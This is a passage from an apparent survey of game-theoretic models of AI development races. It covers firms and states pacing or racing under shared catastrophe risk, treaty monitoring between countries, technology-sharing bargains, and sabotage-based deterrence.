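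Joseph Harrington proposed a harsher response in 1989. In his model, incumbents treat entry as if one of them had cheated, and prices collapse as soon as a new firm appears. A newcomer could not recover even a small setup cost, so it stays out. Collusion can therefore survive nearly free entry, which economists had reason to doubt because any profit would attract newcomers. Kleit and Coate (1991), in *Are Judges Smarter Than Economists?*, describe the profits such an entrant sees from outside as "merely a mirage".

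The threat of permanent racing is weaker in the pacing game because a newcomer still earns something by racing. At r = 0.6, a newcomer that provokes permanent racing gets 1 a year, worth about 1.7 in total, whereas one that joins a lasting slowdown gets 3 a year, worth 5. The threat therefore keeps out only entrants whose entry costs fall between 1.7 and 5, and even they may not believe it. Correia-da-Silva and colleagues note that once the entrant is in, the incumbents earn more by sharing the market than by punishing, so they will probably give in unless they can commit to punishing. For AI developers, carrying out the threat would also bring back the danger they had slowed down to avoid.

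Kleit and Coate also object that customers can pay for entry. A large buyer facing high prices can promise a new firm enough business to cover its costs, whatever happens to prices afterwards. A government that wants its own advanced AI could do the same for a national company and might not care about profit. France tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960, while the existing nuclear powers were observing a pause in testing.

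The leaders could also race until the entrant is too far behind to matter, then slow down again. Cartels have fought some entrants and admitted others. *Entry and Predation*, a study of British shipping cartels between 1879 and 1929, found that the cartels tended to fight weaker entrants, such as those with less money or experience. Wiseman adds that several incumbents can deter an entrant that would have risked a price war against only one, so incumbents have a reason to keep one another in business.

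Whether the leading AI developers can keep a new entrant behind them by racing depends on the entrant's speed. An entrant that copies others and so makes 1.5 years of progress a year gains on the leaders even when they race. Suppose instead that it moves at 0.8 of the leaders' full speed, and that the leaders pace at half speed. The gap then narrows by 0.3 years of progress in each year of pacing and widens by 0.2 in each year of racing, so the leaders would have to race 60% of the time to keep it constant.

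## Models of AI firms racing under a shared risk of disaster

Most of the calculations so far held the danger of disaster fixed or left it out. In practice it probably grows as AI systems become more capable. It may also depend mainly on the most advanced developer, in which case one firm's decision to slow down does little for safety unless the others slow down too. Several models from 2026 include this danger, and in them, restraint depends on how dangerous the technology is and how soon firms learn what their rivals are doing.

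### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that each develop at full speed until they choose to stop, after which they cannot restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While at least one firm is still developing, disaster can occur at a yearly rate λ (lambda), the hazard, which depends on the more advanced firm's technology. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

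A firm that is level with its rival and believes the rival is about to stop can increase its future profits by developing a little longer, but it risks losing them all. Continuing is worthwhile as long as the yearly growth rate of those profits exceeds the yearly hazard. The stopping threshold is the first level of technology at which this is no longer true.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of α = 0.5 a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of β = 0.25 a year. The threshold is then a hazard of 0.5 a year. If the firms could agree on when to stop, they would stop at a hazard of 0.25 a year, because each firm's profit grows at only α − β when both advance. If the hazard doubles every year, competing firms continue for one year past the point both would prefer, with a 30% chance of disaster during that year.

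If the firms can observe each other perfectly, they don't develop past the threshold. Beyond it, a firm whose rival has stopped wants to stop too, so a firm that stops at the threshold knows that its rival will see this and stop at once. The firm prefers that outcome to continuing, even if it could continue while its rival stood still. The argument extends to more than two firms, because the last one still developing would stop and the others can count on that. Unlike a trigger strategy, it involves no threat, since a firm that has stopped for good cannot punish anyone.

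### When news travels slowly

Now suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. News arrives at a rate of ω (omega) a year, so the average delay is 1/ω years. Suppose also that the hazard is constant and higher than α, so both firms would stop immediately if each could see without delay whether the other had stopped.

We can value each course as a multiple of a firm's current yearly profit. If both firms race for ever, their profits grow at α − β, while discounting and the risk of disaster reduce their value at r + λ. (Here r leaves out the risk of disaster, which λ covers.) Racing is therefore worth

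1/(r + λ − α + β).

If a firm stops first, its profit shrinks at the rate β as its rival moves ahead, and the danger continues until the news gets through. Then the rival stops too, and each remaining dollar of yearly profit is worth 1/r. Stopping first is therefore worth

(1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω).

Setting the two values equal and solving for ω gives the minimum news rate:

ω = rα/(λ − α + β).

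If news that a firm has stopped arrives more slowly than this, neither firm gains by stopping first when it expects the other to race until the news arrives. Both firms racing until disaster strikes is then an equilibrium, although stopping together is still one too.

Fudenberg and Koh's example uses r = 0.1 and λ = 1, with α and β as before, which gives a minimum of 1/15, so news could take 15 years on average. The requirement is this lenient because firms that race at λ = 1 can expect a disaster within about a year, so even a small chance that the rival will follow is worth taking. Greater impatience makes the requirement stricter, reducing the longest allowed average delay to 30 months at r = 0.6 and 16 months at r = 1.1.

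If news travels faster than the minimum rate, every equilibrium in the example ends with both firms stopping. But each would rather stop second, because the firm that stops later gains a lead, so both may hold out past the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh put an upper bound on the average length of this overshoot. In the example it is

1/ω + e(λ + β)/(β(ω − ω\*)), with ω\* = e(λ + β)(r + λ + β)/β and e ≈ 2.718.

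The bound applies only when ω is above ω\*, about 18 a year, which means the average delay must be under 20 days. If news takes a week on average, the overshoot is at most about five months, which means a chance of disaster of up to 34%. If it takes a day, the upper limits are 15 days and 4%. The actual overshoot is probably shorter, since Fudenberg and Koh also calculate that when news is fast, firms hold out for a time of roughly the same order as the delay. For average delays between 20 days and 15 years, the theorem shows only that the firms eventually stop.

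### Rivals who may never stop

So far each firm has been sure that its rival would stop if stopping were in its interest. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm is rational with probability p and otherwise a "crazy type" that never stops. They measure trust by the odds p/(1 − p). A firm that thinks AI is nearly harmless would behave like the crazy type, so the model also covers rivals that disagree about the danger.

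A firm loses value if it stops and its rival never does, because the danger continues and the firm falls behind. In the example, its value falls from 1.18 to 0.74 times its current profit. A firm will risk this loss only if it expects to gain enough when its rival is rational, and it could gain in two ways.

The firms can stop together at an agreed time, but each is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. With faster news, a firm loses less by waiting for proof, so stopping together is harder to sustain. Alternatively, one firm can stop first and hope its rival follows. Faster news helps here, because a rational rival follows sooner.

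The table uses trust odds of 0.09, or about an 8% chance that the rival is rational. The middle columns show the gain if the rival is rational, multiplied by these odds. Stopping is worthwhile only if this product is at least 0.44.

| News per year | Average delay | Stopping together | Stopping first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40 months | 0.50 | 0.11 | Stopping at once and racing for ever are both equilibria |
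| 1 | 12 months | 0.28 | 0.32 | Every equilibrium races for ever |
| 2 | 6 months | 0.17 | 0.46 | A firm may gain by stopping first |

As news arrives faster, cooperation therefore becomes impossible once the rate reaches 0.43 a year, an average delay of about 28 months. It becomes possible again only once the rate reaches 1.79 a year, an average delay of less than seven months.

The rows of the table correspond to Fudenberg and Koh's three zones of trust. With medium trust, rational firms can stop together, but neither will stop first, so racing to disaster is also an equilibrium. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With high trust, a firm does better by stopping first whenever its rival is too likely to keep racing, and this limits the chance that two rational firms race forever. This limit is weak near the edge of the high-trust zone. It is 90% in the last row of the table,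 but less than 1% if each firm thinks its rival has a 50% chance of being rational.

With these numbers, faster news can do this harm only if the chance that a rival is rational is between about 7% and 12%. Below about 5%, cooperation is impossible however fast news travels. These percentages are low because the technology in the example is so deadly, and firms need less trust to stop when racing is more dangerous. At a hazard of 0.6 a year instead of 1, the same formulas give a harmful range of 34% to 42%, and cooperation is impossible below 13%.

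### Keeping pace with safety

Under most proposals for AI, developers would slow down but could speed up again later. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each of two firms choose any speed between zero and full speed and change it at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and institutional readiness, rises at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard applies even if the firms pause, because a model that is ahead of safety research stays dangerous.

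If both firms pace, they move along the threshold at speed g and their profits grow at rate g(α − β), so pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times current profit. If they race at a constant hazard λ, racing is worth 1/(r + λ − α + β) times current profit, as before. Both firms do at least as well by pacing when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β).

A second cutoff determines whether racing is a good reply to a rival that always races. If a leading firm drops from full speed to the speed of safety, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α a year and avoids the hazard λ. Racing is the better reply as long as λ is no higher than (1 − g)α. The two cutoffs create three regions:

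| Hazard λ | Equilibria | Range when α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

These equilibria are Markov perfect, meaning that a firm's choice depends only on the two firms' present capabilities and the safety threshold, not on what happened earlier. In the racing-only region, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they face no dilemma. The middle region is a coordination problem like the stag hunt.

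If firms can also respond to past conduct, they can use the grim trigger. Fudenberg and Koh show that permanent pacing is then sustainable exactly when each firm prefers it to mutual racing, provided the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, so that the threat to race is credible. The payoff from racing alone doesn't matter because a rival sees a breach and responds immediately. In the earlier grim-trigger formula, rounds of zero length give δ = 1, leaving only the condition that C exceeds P.

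When the hazard is low, strategies of this kind may all fail. A firm that races faces the same danger as in a mutual race, and its rival can get no further ahead, so it does at least as well as it would in a mutual race. Every equilibrium must therefore give each firm at least its mutual-racing payoff. If the hazard is below the first cutoff and r + λ is above (α² + β²)/(α − β), permanent racing gives the two firms a higher total payoff than any other course. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts with the firms level at the threshold is then permanent racing. With α = 2 and β = 1, r + λ must exceed 5. This condition fails at r = 3, so the theorem leaves open whether firms could sustain partial restraint, although permanent pacing is impossible.

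Whether firms pause also depends on where they start. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, two equally advanced firms that start above the threshold pause until safety catches up if the gap is small. If the gap is larger, they race, because they would lose growth by pausing while the danger continued. At r = 3 and λ = 0.9, the largest gap at which they pause is about 0.06 units of full-speed progress.

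If r is 0.6 a year, as in earlier sections, one unit of time is five years and the largest gap is less than four months of full-speed work. In this example, developers that believe capabilities are already a year ahead of safety would keep racing, although they would have paced if the two had started level.

### How long a secret lead can last

The grim trigger assumes that each firm sees the other's speed immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which a model stays internal for a fixed time L before its developer deploys it. The model earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed. Racing stays hidden for L, so a cheating firm gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond.

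Take α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5 with a constant hazard λ, and measure values from the moment a cheater's first extra progress reaches the market. Pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. While the rival still paces, the cheater's profit grows at a rate of 2 from its own progress and falls at 0.5 from the rival's. After discounting at 3 and allowing for the hazard, its value shrinks at 1.5 + λ. Once the rival races too, it shrinks at 2 + λ. If x = e^(−(1.5+λ)L), cheating is worth

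(1 − x)/(1.5 + λ) + x/(2 + λ).

Pacing is an equilibrium if this is no more than 0.4. The longest tolerable lag therefore solves

e^(−(1.5+λ)L) = 0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ).

The last two columns of the table again take one unit of time as five years.

| Hazard λ | Longest tolerable lag | Chance of disaster in a year of racing | Longest lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 11% | 5 |
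| 0.7 | 0.20 | 13% | 12 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 15% | 21 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 16% | 37 |
| 1.0 or more | Unlimited | 18% or more | Unlimited |

Below λ = 0.5, permanent pacing fails at every lag. From λ = 1 upwards, cheating would be unprofitable even if the rival never found out, because the extra danger costs the cheater more than its lead is worth. Each firm paces to protect its own profits, though mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. Fear of the rival's response matters only between these two values. In the five-year version, this range corresponds to a yearly chance of disaster between roughly 10% and 18%, which is narrow given how much estimates of the danger differ.

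Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could sustain pacing more easily if they committed to revealing internal progress, for instance through an evaluator working inside the company. In their theorem, an internal model does not speed up its developer's research, so the theorem understates how fast a secret lead could grow and how attractive cheating would be. But the model also poses no danger until deployment, and adding that danger would make cheating less attractive.

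### Strategies that spread by imitation

The firms in these models work out the consequences of every move. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes much less reasoning. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers copy strategies that earn more and occasionally try one at random. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), a journal article on the same model, develops the results.

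Developers need to complete W steps to win a large prize. A safe developer completes one step per round and pays for its precautions. An unsafe one completes s steps per round without paying, but has a probability p of losing everything in a disaster. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

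When W is small, the prize matters far more than what developers earn along the way. Two safe developers each expect half the prize, which we can count as 1/2 per round. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast, so each gets s(1 − p)/2. Both developers are therefore better off if both are safe than if both are unsafe when p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth s(1 − p), and leaves the other nothing. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, safety has the higher expected payoff only when 1/2 is more than 3s(1 − p)/2, which means p must be above 1 − 1/(3s).

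At s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers would all be better off if everyone acted safely, but imitation spreads unsafe behavior. In a simulated population of 100 developers, 81% were always unsafe at p = 75% and none were at p = 90%. Conditional safety did not help, because a developer that is safe in the first round falls behind and never catches up. Below 33%, the extra speed is worth the risk even for developers as a group, so enforcing safety would make them worse off.

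When W is very large, the prize matters little, and conditional safety helps keep unsafe conduct rare even if outsiders seldom detect it. This agrees with the folk theorem. With more competitors, unsafe conduct spreads under a wider range of conditions, because a single unsafe team is enough to win.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) adds a strategy that starts unsafe and then copies the rival. In races averaging nine rounds, always being unsafe did best when the maximum risk of losing everything was 10%, the new strategy did best at 60%, and conditional safety did best at 90%. So at moderate risk, reciprocity can still succeed in a form that starts unsafe.

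Imitation is a plausible explanation for how industry habits spread, but the model's population of 100 is a poor match for a few large AI developers. The model also leaves out deliberate moves, such as slowing down to persuade a particular rival to do the same.

### A prize for arriving first

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race with a finish line, unlike either of Fudenberg and Koh's models. Several laboratories each put a constant share of their computing power into capability research until they reach AI that outperforms top human experts. One of them wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chances. A disaster at any laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain.

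Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a laboratory accepts it. Under a common rule that binds everyone, delay costs only the monthly discount rate r, or 0.25%. A racing laboratory needs a reduction of

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of laboratories, π is the prize's share of the total value at stake, and κ (kappa) measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. The first term is higher than r because each laboratory counts only its own share of the hazard it creates. With N = 3, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075 a month, the hurdle is about 8.3%, or 33 times as high as under a common rule.

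The baseline takes two figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which full-speed development lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research and chooses κ to fit. The results are:

| Case | Share of computing power for research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
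|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three laboratories, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |

If one laboratory alone adopts the share set by the common rule, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord requires safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

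The share of the problem attributed to the reward for speed depends on whether that reward is removed first or second. Removing it first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If laboratories already take full account of the hazard they create, removing the reward closes only 39% of the original gap. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, these figures fall to 69% and 20%.

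Gan's formulas also give a version of the stage game. Let the value that a surviving laboratory keeps without the prize be 1. Each laboratory then expects C = 1.59 under the common rule and P = 0.48 in the race. A laboratory that races at 50% while the other two keep the rule expects T = 2.24, and the other two get S = 0.54 each. Its racing raises the chance of catastrophe from 6% to about 39%. If a second laboratory joins the race, it gets 0.92 instead of 0.54, so a threat to race in response would be credible.

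But the laboratories in Gan's model, like those in the static models, choose their research share once and cannot respond to one another. Gan's conclusion that a voluntary pledge would not hold follows partly from this assumption. The model is better evidence of how much laboratories could gain from restraint, and how tempted they would be to abandon it, than of whether they could sustain it.

### Testing the assumptions

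Fudenberg and Koh prove most of their results for two firms. The argument that perfect observation keeps firms from passing the stopping threshold extends to any number of firms, but trust becomes harder with more rivals, since a single firm that never stops leaves all of them in danger. Gan's results also point to more risk with more laboratories. The table above assumes that total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory instead adds its own hazard, individual laboratories may slow down, but total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five laboratories.

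A known hazard is a stronger assumption. Spread evenly over 18 months, a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a hazard of 0.92 a year, a 25% chance to 0.19 and a 10% chance to 0.07. The cutoffs in the five-year version of the example are 0.1 and 0.2 a year, so of the two equilibria, only pacing exists at the highest estimate, both exist at the middle one, and only racing exists at the lowest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%. Those surveys don't ask about an 18-month race, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that ordinary disagreement about the danger spans all three regions.

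As in the one-shot stag hunt, one confident firm is enough to prevent permanent pacing. In the same example, a firm that puts λ at 0.4 values mutual racing at 0.42 and pacing at 0.40, so it races even if its rival puts λ at 0.9.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that the safety threshold rises on its own and that both firms agree on where it is. If safety advances at a fifth of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs rise from 0.1 and 0.2 a year to 0.16 and 0.32, so firms will pace only if the technology is more dangerous. In reality, safety progress depends on what developers spend on it, and a developer can claim that its own model is still below the threshold.

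In Gan's model, if every laboratory raises its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, racing laboratories respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. If safety research produced nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, so even a common rule would not slow development.

In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ends when the firms stop, but Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a technology that stays dangerous afterwards. Stopping then protects a firm only from further increases in the hazard, so the firm continues as long as its profit growth exceeds the yearly increase in the hazard divided by r + λ, the discount rate plus the current hazard. A higher hazard also makes a firm less likely to survive long enough to benefit from stopping. If the hazard grows at 40% a year, the ratio therefore never reaches 0.4, and a firm whose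 profits grow at 50% a year never stops, however high the hazard becomes.

Finally, a disaster in the model ends both firms' profits but does them no other harm. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society, but it would be harder if firms expected to survive a disaster. In the deployment example, if each disaster only halved both firms' profits, a hazard of 0.9 would have the same effect as one of 0.45. That is below the cutoff of 0.5, so permanent pacing would fail even if each firm could see the other's progress immediately.

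## Models of AI restraint between states

In Gan's model of competing laboratories, a common rule removed most of the risk of catastrophe. A government can impose such a rule only on laboratories in its own country. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates that if one country adopted the rule alone, a rival six months behind would overtake it after about 14 months.

### How long a mutual pause can last

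Gan then considers an agreement in which a leading country and a follower both stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. In simulations, a two-year mutual pause lowers the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the danger ends once either country has AI that surpasses human scientists. If each country's programme stays dangerous until that country has such AI itself, the pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 79%.

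Either country could secretly resume development. Gan studies that temptation using a game with simpler, invented payoffs. If there is no catastrophe, each country gets 1 for surviving. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless only one advances, in which case that country gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Mutual pausing is therefore worth C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. The same arithmetic gives T = 3.2 for advancing alone, P = 1.0 for mutual advancing and S = 0.6 for pausing alone.

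The response window is the time a country has to react usefully to the other's secret advance. If the follower cheats, the leader's window is the time the follower needs to catch up with the leader's frozen frontier, minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. The follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because about 81% of its progress at first comes from copying the leader, and copying slows as the gap closes.

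Inspections turn up evidence of cheating at an average rate of m findings a month, so a cheat comes to light within a window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). If it does, the other country restarts and both get P. If not, the cheater gets T. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of timely discovery is at least

(T − C)/(T − P) = 0.7/2.2 = 32%.

This is the grim-trigger threshold, with the chance of discovery replacing the discount factor. A 12-month window requires about 0.032 discoveries a month, or one every 31 months on average.

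Each country's gain from cooperating, C − P = 1.5, also limits how much it will monitor. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers a country's payoff by 27m, where m is the number of findings a month, so neither country will choose an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that rate, the shortest window that still deters cheating is 6.89 months.

The window shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats, because both countries go on installing chips. In the model, their computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power to make the same progress.

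| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing pays 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough inspections. The change comes at month 18.9, although the visible gap between them is the same as on the first day. That date depends heavily on the assumptions:

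| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. Gan lowers the risk under a mutual pause from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of cooperation, C, to 2.6. This reduces the temptation to cheat, and each country will pay more for monitoring. In the half-cost case, the game stops applying at month 31.8, because any cheating that starts after that could not succeed before the pause is scheduled to end.

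The last row of the table is the most worrying for countries that are nearly equal. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement could start only if monitoring were cheaper. If the countries were also equal in capability, a cheater would be ahead immediately, and an agreement could hold only if a lead had to be at least 6.9 months to be decisive.

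### What a single review leaves out

A 32% chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable in this example, but a government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of getting away with it. Even if both countries spent their whole gain from cooperation on monitoring, the chance of getting away with cheating would still be about 51% with a 12-month window. Governments that feared the other side might miscalculate would want far more monitoring than either country would pay for.

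The threat to restart can also fail. In Gan's game, with simulated risks of 2.3% for a three-year pause and 80% for a race, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart if the other side cheats, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation holds only from then until month 10.4.

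The game also assumes that being overtaken is a strategic loss in itself. In the simulation, a follower that cheated throughout the pause would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still finish first, at month 39.6. The agreement's timing therefore matters only if a country could do something important with a temporary lead.

The game covers one review period, in which the countries choose once whether to pause or cheat, and a finding allows one response. Findings are always true and public. There are no later rounds in which to punish or forgive, so patience plays no part and this is not a full repeated game. Gan notes that repeated renewals could make agreement easier, since a cheater would also lose the gains from future periods. But if both countries could calculate that cooperation would fail after month 18.9, those gains would shrink as the date approached. The game doesn't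 show whether an agreement with a foreseeable end would last even until then.

### Technology in return for restraint

A follower might give up racing if the leader gave it something in return. In their draft paper *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study such a bargain in an infinitely repeated game. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they don't build weapons.

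In one model, two states build up AI knowledge by paying for research, which succeeds at random. Either state's research can cause accidents that hurt both, and any discovery may be the breakthrough that ends the race. The states can cooperate through a bargain in which the laggard does no research and the leader hands over one unit of older technology after each discovery, so the gap between them stays constant. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If the leader withholds technology or the laggard starts researching, cooperation ends for good.

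The laggard saves the cost of research and still receives new technology. The leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. Whether these gains are enough to sustain restraint depends on how far behind the laggard is. When ordinary AI advances bring only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race, sometimes without getting anything in return. When the benefits are moderate, the laggard always prefers racing to getting nothing, and restraint requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large. A close laggard would rather try to win, while a distant one poses too little threat for the leader to offer it anything for staying out.

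In one example with a discount factor of 0.95, the bargain works only when the leader is two discoveries ahead. The laggard races if the lead is one discovery, and the leader stops sharing if it is three or more. If the penalty for losing the race falls from 4 to 1 per round, the bargain fails at every gap because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share. A higher penalty for losing can therefore make this kind of cooperation easier.

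Sharing technology with a laggard can sustain restraint where paying it cash would fail. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind every year, until the leader can stop paying without provoking a race. The laggard foresees this and starts racing before it gets that far behind. The leader foresees that and stops paying even earlier, so the deal may never begin. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, and this threat gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal.

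Stafford and Trager also consider the bargain when one side's conduct is hidden. A laggard that can research in secret will sometimes cheat, but not if the breakthrough is probably far off or if accidents, which would reveal the research, are likely. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can promise to share one unit of technology on a fixed schedule. Such a deal may collapse through bad luck, because a leader that has made no discoveries eventually has nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

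The bargain removes one racer but doesn't produce mutual pacing, because nothing in the model makes the leader slow down or spend more on safety. It also conflicts with Gan's advice for keeping the response window open. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so a leader worried about secret advances has reason to withhold the technology it would hand over under this bargain.

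### Waiting until a technology is safer

States may also hold back because they can learn to use a technology safely while they wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait. They can deploy a powerful version, which is more likely both to win the contest and to cause a disaster, or a weaker and safer one. Their knowledge grows at random, and a state that reaches the highest level can deploy without danger. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the contest lowers the loser's payoff by e, which measures enmity as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

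The condition for waiting is simple when the states are level. If both wait until one of them has mastered the technology, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected cost is e/2. Suppose deploying now would end the contest with probability a, which includes a probability d of disaster. The expected cost of deploying is then d + (1 − a)e/2, and waiting is at least as good when

d ≥ ae/2.

With e = 0.6 and a = 0.5, both states wait if deploying carries at least a 15% risk of disaster. A laggard that is certain to lose if it waits has an expected loss of e rather than e/2, so it would accept a risk of up to 30%. Stafford and colleagues therefore find that a level race can be safer than one with a clear leader, if enmity is high and the laggard's cruder technology gives it a reasonable chance of winning. A laggard with almost no chance of winning tends to wait.

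In this model, safety research can increase the total chance of disaster. In one example with e = 0.3, when the most powerful version available to a state carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys it. If research lowers that risk to just under 17%, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage. Further safety improvements then reduce the total chance of disaster.

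In Stafford and colleagues' model, states hold back because they fear disaster, as in the pacing equilibria of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Stafford and colleagues also study only Markov perfect equilibria, so neither state can punish the other for past actions. The model therefore shows when states would hold back without threats of punishment, and allowing such threats could only widen the range of possible outcomes.

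### Sabotage as punishment

In most of the models so far, the punishment for racing is more racing, which takes time to hurt the cheater and adds to the shared danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a different threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to dominate AI alone, its rivals disable the project. They might begin with covert interference or cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold without some threat of force.

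In the pacing game, suppose sabotage leaves a cheater with 0 a year instead of the 1 it would get from mutual racing. The threshold for δ falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and at r = 0.6 the longest tolerable detection lag grows from 13.9 months to about 18. Sabotage matters more when cheating brings a lasting lead worth 2 a year, because the threat of racing could not deter that cheating however short the detection lag. Sabotage that destroyed the lead would deter it at lags of up to about 18 months.

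Sabotage may also start a war. Suppose, using Gan's payoffs, that a country has caught its rival cheating. Restarting its own programme is worth 1.0, while sabotage that succeeds peacefully restores the 2.5 it had under the agreement. If a war is worth −10, sabotage is the better response only when the chance of war is below 12%. If a war is worth −50, the limit is just under 3%. A rival has little reason to fear sabotage if it thinks war is more likely than that and knows that the other country agrees.

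False alarms also do more harm when the punishment is sabotage than when it is racing. Rivals that race for a few months by mistake can return to pacing, but they cannot undo a war. If mistaken sabotage occurs once a year and carries a 5% chance of war each time, the chance of war over five years is 23%. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reduce such dangers by keeping lines of communication open and building data centres away from cities.

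Several critics doubt that rivals could judge when to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials and developers in January 2025. The spying needed to watch a rival can also help a state steal that rival's methods. If each side thinks the other is about to strike, each has a reason to strike first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that states are likely to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power, because nobody can count AI the way they can count missiles.

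The AGI race also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the difference Ash described, that an AGI race allows no second strike. In a nuclear standoff, the more destructive a war would be, the more a state must expect to gain before it strikes first. In the AGI race, waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely, so the prospect of a worse disaster does not discourage deployment. Sabotage can provide the missing restraint only if it comes before the rival's system is ready. A state must therefore act on what its rival seems about to achieve, and the evidence for that will usually be weaker than evidence of what the rival has already done.

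*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, defends MAIM by replying that the tension comes from superintelligence itself. A state that feared permanent defeat would consider sabotage whether or not anyone had proposed a doctrine, and agreed measures could make that less dangerous. This is a fair answer to critics who compare MAIM with a world in which nobody would think of attacking, but it does not show that the threat would produce restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the threat would slow governments down only if they already believed in it. They also expect such deterrence to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will change what a rival has to find and destroy. If covert methods stopped working, a state that discovered a breach would have to either attack openly or let the breach pass.

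## Experiments with people and language models

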